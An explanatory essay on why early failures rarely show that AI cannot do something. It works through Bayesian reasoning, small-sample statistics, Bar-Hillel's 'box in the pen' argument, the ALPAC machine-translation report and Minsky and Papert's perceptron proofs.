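# Early feasibility assessments and premature claims that AI cannot do something

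## What can a poor early result show?

A feasibility assessment is a study of whether given means can reach a goal, usually done before the technology is mature. Engineers assess designs this way, funding bodies assess research programmes, and doctors assess treatments before they commit to a full trial. In medicine, *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) reduces the purpose of such a study to finding out whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it and, if so, how. An impossibility claim is the much stronger statement that nobody can reach the goal, either by a particular method or by any method.

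Premature claims that AI cannot do something often begin with an early test. A system does badly, nobody establishes why, and people start to cite the result as proof that the goal is out of reach. Critics made such claims about machine translation in 1960, and in 2026 they still make them about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A bad result is usually evidence of something, but how strongly it supports a conclusion depends on how broad the conclusion is and how likely the system was to fail even if the goal was achievable.

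### How far a conclusion reaches

An invented example helps here. A dairy cooperative wants to detect udder infections from the sound of cows' calls. Its engineer writes a program that compares each call with stored recordings of sick animals, and she tries it on thirty cows that a vet has diagnosed. The program misses all thirty. At least four conclusions are on offer, each at a different claim level:

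1. This system on this test: the program missed thirty infected cows out of thirty.
2. This method: comparing calls with stored recordings cannot detect infection.
3. Present technology: no microphone and software available today can detect infection from calls.
4. Any technology: nothing ever will, perhaps because sick and healthy cows sound the same.

The result directly shows only that this system did poorly on this test. To show that the method cannot work, the engineer has to establish that the problem was comparing calls with recordings, and that a better microphone or ten times as many recordings would not have helped. Showing that present technology cannot do the task requires somebody to have tried the serious alternatives. The claim that no technology could ever do it is a claim about cows, so testing more programs is a slow and indirect way to support it.

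Claims at different levels also stay true for different lengths of time. "Present technology cannot do this" applies only to the time of writing, even if the writer gives no date, so it can be true one year and false three years later without anyone having made a mistake. Much of the confusion comes from the word "cannot", since in conversation "the program cannot hear infection" could mean any of the four.

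### Performance and capability

Suppose a milking pump was running during all thirty recordings. The thirty misses then describe the program's performance, meaning what a system did on a particular test. Performance is only evidence of capability, which is what the system could do under suitable conditions.

The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker actually says, including mistakes). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare machines with humans had mostly neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals routinely rely on it. For example, babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands rather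 than because they do not know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists instead showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies stared measurably longer at the floating one.

This does not excuse every failure. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

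His machine cases are mostly about convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to classify images from labelled examples. These networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, which has no option like "stripes on a swirly background", and some confidently label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle". The error seems alien to human vision, but when Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. Other networks labelled a cat with the skin texture of an elephant "elephant". When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture was useless as a clue, the networks began to classify by shape, which they had always been able to learn but had not needed in their earlier training.

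Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from cases like these: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or give each a version of the task that suits it. One failure persisted under all three rules. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues wrote of a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output.

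Firestone accepted that the difference was deep, but he limited the conclusion to "these machine-learning implementations" and allowed that another test might still reveal the ability. That caution seems to have been wise. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that, contrary to earlier suggestions, visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections. The nine networks had still failed, but this finding cast doubt on the claim about every network of their type.

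The same problem is more acute with language models, because their results depend so much on how one asks. A language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that researchers use to bring out what a model can do. One common technique is to have the model write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. A benchmark score therefore measures a model's performance under one particular choice of elicitation.

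Benchmarks also impose task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which measures whether one understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations show the relevant competence. Spelling questions are also demanding in this way, because a model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares failure on such a question to a limit of perception, from which little follows about the model's ability to think. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies Chomsky's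 distinction between competence and performance to language models in general. Besides task demands, it lists limits on computation and interference between mechanisms inside the model as reasons a competent model may fail.

### When a cause is established

The noisy pump is so far only a plausible explanation. To establish a cause, someone has to change the suspected factor and see whether the result changes. The engineer can switch off the pump and record the same thirty cows again, keeping everything else the same. If the program now finds twenty of them, the noise was a cause of the failure. If it still misses all thirty, noise was not the whole explanation, though it may have been one of two obstacles that were each enough to make the test fail.

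In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), output length affected failures in one set-up but not, within the range tested, in another. Five of 300 runs of DeepSeek's models on mathematics problems ended in a particular kind of execution failure, and all five failures disappeared when the researchers allowed longer outputs. With Qwen models on a different set of questions, the researchers cut the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, and no such failure appeared in any of 450 paired runs. Someone who had only the first result might well have blamed the output limit for such failures in every set-up.

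Another approach is to give the model answers to the earlier steps on which a task depends. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, scores a model on a task without these answers, then with correct ones, and then with wrong ones. If the correct answers raise the score a lot, the trouble is in the earlier steps.

Without some intervention of this kind, a failure to do something looks the same as a failure to try. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models reply to people in crisis, makes this point about replies that omit something they should contain. The researchers probed 22 models separately and found that only 4.1% of the lost marks were due to models being unable, even when given the criterion, to tell a reply that met it from one that didn't. But being able to recognize a good reply doesn't mean a model can always write one. When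 the researchers gave a model back its own account of what was missing, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision. Suppose a reader thinks, before any test, that there is a 30% chance that the goal is impossible. If it is impossible, the test is certain to fail. If it is possible, an early test may well fail anyway, say 90% of the time, because most first attempts are crude. After the failure, the probability that the goal is impossible is

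0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.30 / 0.93 ≈ 32%.

The reader has moved by two percentage points. Now suppose that the technology is mature and the test a good one, so that it would fail only 20% of the time if the goal were possible:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 68%.

Both tests failed, and the failures may have looked identical, but if the goal was within reach, the early failure would have been much less surprising than the mature one. On these numbers, about fifteen early failures provide as much evidence as one mature failure, provided the early failures are independent of each other. They would not be independent if all fifteen teams had recorded beside the same model of milking pump.

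The weak point in this calculation is the 90%. The reader has to estimate it from the record of early attempts at comparable things, or from judgement, and people who disagree about a failure are often disagreeing about this number without having stated it. An established cause can settle part of the dispute. If the engineer shows that the pump would have drowned out any call, the test was bound to fail whether or not the task was possible, and the probability stays at 30%. In the original case, the sceptic is still entitled to the two-point increase, because an early failure is some evidence of impossibility, though weak.

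### Small studies and zero successes

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if an effect of a stated size exists. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. A study with little power will probably produce a null result, meaning that it finds no significant effect, whether or not the treatment works.

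Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and a procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed. A trial also has roughly a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. The null result was about 95% likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule it should not have changed anyone's view of whether that difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data, by the usual standard) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

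Counting null results does not show that an effect is absent. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, so a simple count would have suggested that the treatment didn't work. When researchers pooled the data, they found that it reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland attribute doctors' long delay in recognizing the treatment's value to the lack of significance in most of the individual trials.

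Early studies are especially prone to the problem because they are deliberately small. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for pilot trials, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) note that such trials will usually lack the power to test whether a treatment works, and recommend against formal hypothesis tests of effectiveness.

When a system has never succeeded, the number of trials still sets an upper limit on its plausible success rate. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of approximately 3/n, known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and were inclined to report a risk of zero. For the thirty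 cows the limit is 3/30, so a program with a true detection rate of about 10% could still have missed every one. Such a program would be useless on a farm, but if it flagged a smaller share of healthy cows than of sick ones, it would show that the calls carry some trace of illness.

More trials lower the limit but don't bring it to zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of how training changes the reasoning of language models, applies the rule to 128 attempts at a problem with no correct answer among them, which leaves a success rate of up to about 2.3%. The paper treats success in that region as effectively a zero-probability event "under the current model parameters", a qualification that matters because further training changes the parameters. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound to be conservative can backfire in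 later decisions, and recommends stating prior knowledge openly and working from the full range of uncertainty. The engineer who knows about the pump should not report 10% as if the thirty cows were her only evidence.

### Proofs, and decisions about money

Failed trials, however many, do not prove that something is impossible. A proof of impossibility starts from stated assumptions and shows that nothing satisfying them can reach the goal. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but it can be done if the straightedge has two marks on it. The theorems that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969 about simple neural networks also depend on stated assumptions, and may not hold for networks that don't meet them.

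The cooperative could also have a modest proof. If the calls of sick and healthy cows follow exactly the same statistical distribution, then hearing a call does not change the probability of infection, and no program that receives only the calls can do better than guessing. This argument is valid, but its premise is an empirical claim about cows, and thirty misses by one program beside a noisy pump are very weak evidence for it.

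"Impossible" is also different from "not worth funding now". The American government's sponsors of machine translation needed the second kind of judgement from the ALPAC committee in 1966. Eldridge and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how the results of a pilot trial will determine whether they proceed, proceed with changes, or stop. Stopping may be right even when success is possible. If the engineer puts the chance of a working detector at 10%, its value at €2 million and the cost of development at €500,000, the expected return is €200,000. That is less than the cost, so the cooperative should probably spend its money on something else. If another firm then publishes a large collection of cow recordings and the cost drops to €100,000, the project becomes worth funding, even though the chance of success is still 10%.

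## Did the 1966 ALPAC report find machine translation impossible?

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) did not find machine translation impossible. It told the American government in 1966 that useful machine translation did not exist, that none was in sight, and that there was little need for it. Six years earlier, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made the much stronger claim that no program could ever match a good human translator. The two assessments are easy to confuse because both were pessimistic and recommended machine aids for human translators instead.

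### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel had taken up machine translation in 1951 and organised the field's first international conference the following year. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), which surveyed the field for the United States Office of Naval Research in February 1959, already called fully automatic high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody edits the text before or after the machine translates it. "High quality" meant the standard of an average human translator, including occasional mistakes.

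Bar-Hillel gave his famous example a year later, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence reads, "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing implement or an enclosure for small children. Any reader of English picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

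Bar-Hillel explained that readers know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen, and neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that information. Many researchers hoped to manage without it. In a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that one could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this was true only of readers who understand the surrounding words. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing implement will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

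So far this is a good argument against a method. Bar-Hillel's colleagues made the obvious reply that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued briefly that people cannot store all the facts they know and must infer most of them. Somebody who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room, for example, also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but said there was "so far no serious proposal" for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

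This last step has to extend the argument from one method to every imaginable program, and it seems much too weak for that. The lack of a serious proposal in 1960 doesn't show that none could be made later. The infinity of facts isn't an obstacle in itself either, since people cope with it using finite brains, as Bar-Hillel had just explained. He had identified missing world knowledge as a cause of failure, then ruled out the remedy before anyone had tried it. Macklovitch (1995) later explained that the pen sentence requires both expectations about sizes and an ability to reason with them. That describes more exactly what computers lacked, but it doesn't show that they cannot have it.

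His wording also shifts between claims about present technology and its near successors and claims about any technology. He opens the paper by calling fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", and he repeats that phrase when he sums up the argument. But "imaginable program" covers any technology, as does his closing remark that a few per cent of the problem will stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Two years later he dropped most of the caution. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) told readers of the *Times Literary Supplement* that complete automation was "wholly utopian" and that, even for scientific texts, machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He dismissed speculation about machines that learn as, at best, premature.

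The practical part of the 1960 paper is more modest and has held up better. Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often sentences like his occurred, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they occur at all, a service that promises human-quality translation needs a person, called a post-editor, to correct the machine's output. He also warned against being impressed by partial progress. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, one for each combination of word meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain and the work looks nearly done, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent.

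### What the committee measured

In 1963, after funding machine translation research for about a decade, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation asked for independent advice. The resulting committee, chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964, and the National Academy of Sciences published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). The members agreed that an agency could justify such research either as worthwhile science or as a way to make translation cheaper, better or more available. They judged the research by the second aim because it had motivated much of the work.

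The ALPAC committee began by asking whether anyone needed more translation, and found that hardly anyone did. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Another 500 or so were registered as looking for work in Washington, where the employment service had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee saw no sense in trying "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". In *ALPAC*, the machine translation historian John Hutchins (1996) objects that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies that wanted to read Russian, and ignored commercial needs and every other language.

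As for quality, the committee cited a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which compared people reading human translations of Russian documents with people reading output from the Air Force's system, either raw or post-edited. Compared with readers of the human translation, they did worse on every measure:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
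| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are serious, but smaller than one would expect if the translations were gibberish. The last figure is odd because post-editing the earth science texts barely improved comprehension.

The committee also paid for an experiment by one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John B. Carroll. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought, and drew 144 sentences from each. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text), without being told which translations came from machines. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and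 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A rating of 5 meant that the general idea was clear "only after considerable study". As an indirect test of fidelity, the students also judged how much a careful English version of the original added to what they had understood. These judgments ranked the six translations in almost the same order. Eighteen people who could read Russian gave similar ratings.

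Scores varied a lot from sentence to sentence, and some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Carroll expected machine translations to improve and offered his scale as a way to measure how close they came to human ones.

### Who pays for slow reading?

Raw machine output was cheap to produce, so the committee had to work out whether it was cheap to use. For every thousand Russian words, it put the saving from raw machine translation at

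S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours a reader needs for each version. The figures were $21.60 for a human translation, $7.63 for the machine's, $10 an hour for the reader, and 0.16 hours of reading against 0.08. This gives S = 13.97 − 0.80N, so the machine saves money if there are up to 17 readers and loses it from the eighteenth onwards. One agency sent about 90% of its translations to 175 readers, at which point the loss is about $126 per thousand words. Bar-Hillel had made much the same calculation in 1962, with a hundred scientists who each lost six minutes a page.

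The result is quite sensitive to reading time. The committee used Carroll's experiment to assume that raw output takes twice as long to read, but readers in the other study took only 21% longer. With that figure, the break-even point rises from 17 readers to about 83. Machine translation still costs more for documents with 175 readers, though by a much smaller margin, and this excludes the cost of misunderstandings.

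Post-editing did not make machine translation economical either. The Air Force paid about $36 per thousand Russian words for post-edited output, compared with $40 for its own translators, $33 for contractors and the $21.60 that the Joint Publications Research Service would have charged. The average document took 109 days. In a small trial with 23 translators, the average speed was 8.7 words a minute whether they translated from scratch or corrected machine output. But the four fastest translators produced 34% less when they switched to post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Eight people found post-editing harder than translation, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. Hutchins complains, with some justification, that the committee turned these mixed results into a negative verdict in its main text, where it quoted at length a physicist who had found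 editing as slow as translating.

### Errors without causes

The committee printed passages from a Russian article on space biology, as translated by four systems, to show readers what machine translation looked like. The Bunker-Ramo Corporation's program often left the reader to choose between alternatives, such as "earth/land/soil" for what radiation belts surround and "onion/bow" for one of the kinds of seed used in the experiments. The Computer Concepts program left dozens of Russian words untranslated. The Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The fourth system, which Georgetown University had developed and the European atomic agency Euratom ran in Italy, translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets" and left "rats" untranslated.

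The samples clearly contain errors but don't show what caused them. The missing word for "rats" is a gap in the dictionary. The mistranslations "cages" and "fabrics" are closer to Bar-Hillel's problem, because the Russian words have both meanings, but a glossary made for biology would probably have fixed them without any knowledge of the world.

The committee had two counts of translation errors. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had classified 7,573 corrections that post-editors made to about 200 pages of machine-translated Russian science. Omitted words accounted for 35% of the corrections, wrong words for 26%, word order for 13%, and choices left to the reader for 12%. More than half of the omitted words were the articles "a" and "the", which Russian does not have. In IBM's count, words with several meanings caused 59% of the errors in one article and 16% in another.

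An engineer can use counts like these to see where the output is bad, but not why. The committee reported no test in which somebody added the missing words to a dictionary and translated the same article again to see which errors remained. It arguably didn't need such a test to decide whether the Air Force was getting value for money, but it needed one much more to judge the future of machine translation.

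### What the committee concluded

The committee defined machine translation as going by algorithm from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. It wrote that nobody had yet achieved this for general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Near the end of the National Academy of Sciences report, it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. Both statements are about the technology of the time, an unrestricted range of scientific text, and output that nobody corrects. The committee also wrote that no one could guarantee that machine translation would not arrive suddenly or quickly, although it thought this "very unlikely".

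It then quoted Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that the existing systems served no useful purpose without post-editing, but he was far more confident than the committee that "we will some day reach the point where this will be feasible". He said the field lacked basic knowledge and it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it. In 1964 he had written that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text. This was close to Bar-Hillel's diagnosis, but Yngve treated the problem of understanding as one for research to solve.

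The committee thought it wise to press on "in the name of science", provided nobody expected this to improve practical translation. It recommended support for computational linguistics, including experiments in translation, and for practical aids such as the specialised glossaries that a computer was already producing for German military translators. Before publication, some of those involved worried that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well, so Pierce added a recommendation of $2.5 to $3 million a year for that research.

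According to Hutchins, the public received a very different message. Other scientists and general readers concluded that machine translation was hopeless, an interest in it became something "to keep quiet about", and thirty years later many people still repeated its failure as an indisputable fact. Little of this comes from the committee's wording, which included the qualifiers "immediate" and "predictable" and a page from Yngve.

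### Was the committee fair?

One of Hutchins's three main complaints about the evidence is that it makes the field look as if it had gone backwards in ten years. After the four samples, the committee printed sentences from a demonstration that Georgetown and IBM had given in January 1954, and remarked that the older output was more readable. But the 1954 system was built for a small, carefully restricted set of sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal", whereas the later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared them for. The criticism is fair about the impression the comparison gives, but less fair as a charge of dishonesty, because the committee did say that the early text was "simple, or selected", and its point was that the demonstration had misled people.

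The second complaint seems stronger. Only the Air Force and Euratom systems were fully operational; the other two were experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention. The Computer Concepts program left dozens of words untranslated, but that output turned out to be poor evidence of what its designer could build. The program was apparently a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the Air Force itself adopted in 1970 and the European Commission adopted a few years later.

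The much-quoted figure of $20 million is for government spending on machine translation "and closely related subjects". Hutchins found that it included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $35,033 for conferences, $101,250 for research in Cambridge, England, and about $1.36 million for linguistic work in Pennsylvania that few people considered machine translation even then. Nearly $12 million consisted of lump sums from the armed services, with no recipients listed, and he suspects that much of the Air Force's share was spent on computer equipment. He estimates that spending on American research was $12 to $13 million.

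He nevertheless concedes that the translations were poor, that they did not justify the money spent, and that the committee was right to ask for translators' aids and more basic research. He credits the report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, but thinks people exaggerate its effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. Sponsors were evidently losing patience before the committee met, and the report probably made an existing decline in funding much steeper.

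### The opposite recommendation

Five years after ALPAC, the Air Force commissioned the University of Texas to study whether fully automatic high-quality translation, in Bar-Hillel's sense, was a justifiable long-range goal. About twenty specialists took part, including Bar-Hillel. In *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended support for research "on the grounds that quality translation can be achieved in the near future".

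Few groups had received any money in the previous five years, so most could only update old systems. The specialists therefore had few new results to cite and based their views partly on work from before the cuts. Because funding was so scarce, the lack of progress after 1966 is also weak evidence about whether progress was possible. Optimists argued that computers and programming had improved so much that language was the only fundamental problem left. Paul Garvin, who had developed the Bunker-Ramo system, thought that researchers had identified the basic linguistic problems and could produce acceptable output in five to ten years with adequate funding. In an article that the study cites, three Soviet researchers estimated about five years and said that ALPAC had confused the practical state of machine translation with its scientific prospects.

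Others at the meetings were much more pessimistic. The linguist John Ross said that even the sentence "Birds sing" was full of unsolved problems. Lehmann and Stachowitz answered that one can translate it into German as "Vögel singen" without solving them, which is a good reply to the idea that translation must wait for a complete theory of language. They were less optimistic about ambiguity. They ranked systems by the information available to them, from words alone, through syntax and meaning, to context and finally knowledge of the world. A system at the top level would know that "Eisenhower folgte Truman" means that Eisenhower succeeded Truman, not that he obeyed him. They judged the top two levels unattainable at the time, so they had not answered Bar-Hillel on this point.

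The participants also disagreed about how good existing systems were. Michael Zarechnak, who ran the Georgetown system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called its output about 80% complete, while Bar-Hillel put it at 35 to 40% and expected a gain of 15% from five more years of linguistic work. One participant suggested that Zarechnak was measuring how much information got through, while Bar-Hillel was measuring how well the output read. At some sites, scientists preferred a crude machine translation the next day to a human one a week later, which is some evidence that ALPAC's standard of "useful" did not fit every user. But several participants wanted a proper experiment before drawing conclusions from this preference.

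By 1971 Bar-Hillel himself wanted to give up full automation only "for the time being", and he recommended further research. The dates the optimists predicted were badly wrong. Lehmann also led one of the projects that stood to gain from new funding, so the recommendation deserves some of the suspicion due to any field's estimate of its own prospects.

### What later systems did to the arguments

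Machine translation had its first clear success with the kind of text that ALPAC had discounted. In a footnote, the committee acknowledged that machines had translated simple or selected text excellently, but said this had "no practical and limited theoretical significance". From 1977, Météo, a system built at the University of Montreal, translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French every day. The bulletins had a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, and people needed them in both languages.

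Progress on general text took longer and came from a different method. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate the probabilities of translations, without writing a grammar of either language. This undercut the assumption, shared by ALPAC, Yngve and the Texas group, that better translation would have to come from better linguistics. It did less to weaken Bar-Hillel's argument, because statistical systems chose words mostly from short stretches of neighbouring text, and his inkstand example is a problem for systems that work this way.

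Neural networks, which Google began using in its translation service in 2016, take account of the whole sentence and its word order. Large language models also learn a good deal about the sizes of boxes and playpens, because their training text covers almost every subject, so nobody had to compile the universal encyclopaedia by hand. Bar-Hillel had considered giving machines such an encyclopaedia and dismissed the idea. He had separately called learning machines premature, but he did not consider that a machine might learn what the encyclopaedia would contain.

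His own sentence is now a poor test, because models have probably read discussions of it. But he noted that his problem arises before translation itself, in working out what a word means, so tests within English are directly relevant. WinoGrande is a large set of such puzzles, modelled on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to know about sizes to tell what "it" refers to. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and people score about 94%. Some of GPT-4's score may come from accidental clues in the wording. Even so, the score is very hard to reconcile with the claim that no imaginable program could use such knowledge.

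The claim that machines would fall short of good translators on some sentences has held up much better. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched human quality on Chinese news. But when Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators judge whole documents instead of isolated sentences, the translators preferred the human version more strongly. A year later Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer tested six systems on sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. The systems often followed the stereotype and gave the doctor a masculine form. Current language models are newer than both studies and do better. Even so, the 2024 findings of the field's main annual competition were subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and machine translation remains particularly weak for languages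 with little written text. Having a person correct the output is still a sensible precaution for contracts or medical instructions.

ALPAC's forecast was correct for the period it covered, since nothing close to useful unedited machine translation of general scientific text appeared in the next few years. Its cost argument now favours machine translation. If people can read a machine translation as fast as a human one, the term for readers' time drops out of ALPAC's formula, and the saving is the difference in price, however many readers there are. ALPAC's judgement about demand looks worst today. The committee measured need by what agencies were asking translators to do at 1960s prices, but people now use machine translation for messages, reviews and web pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

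## Did Minsky and Papert prove that neural networks could not work?

No, but unlike Bar-Hillel and ALPAC, they did prove something. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that a simple type of neural network needs impractically large parts for some tasks that look easy. They only guessed that extending the idea to networks with more layers would lead nowhere. Many readers did not distinguish the guess from the theorems and concluded that neural networks were a dead end.

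### One unit and four inequalities

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them, each of which has an adjustable strength called a weight. A threshold unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1:

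| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. If the inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, the output unit receives 1 when one input is active and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer. Researchers knew this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins described the limitation and the remedy in a 1961 review, and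 added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied a version of the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Their version can compute exclusive-or, although people often credit them with proving that perceptrons cannot. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had a "retina" of 400 input points in a 20 × 20 grid. Fixed, random wiring connected these to 512 association units, and only the connections from those units to the eight output units had adjustable weights. Rosenblatt had shown that if suitable weights exist, his training rule will find them after a finite number of corrections.

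Minsky and Papert allowed each association unit to compute any function of the points it received. A unit that receives both x₁ and x₂ can compute their product, so a perceptron can compute exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. They called the largest number of points that any single unit would have to receive the order of the perceptron. A perceptron can do a task by combining local evidence if the order needed stays the same however large the retina is. If the order grows with the retina, some units have to receive more and more of the picture, and the evidence is no longer local.

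The worst case is parity, the task of telling whether the number of black points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity on a retina of n points, at least one association unit has to receive all n. Parity doesn't depend on where the black points are, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the retina keeps the answers correct. The weighted sum then depends only on the number of black points, t, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most the order, k. For parity, this polynomial has to cross the threshold each time t goes up by one, so it crosses n times as t goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

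The weights also become enormous. If each association unit checks whether all its points are black, and the sums for odd and even pictures must differ by at least 1, the largest weight for a picture of n points is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. For the Mark 1's 400 points, that is about 10¹²⁰.

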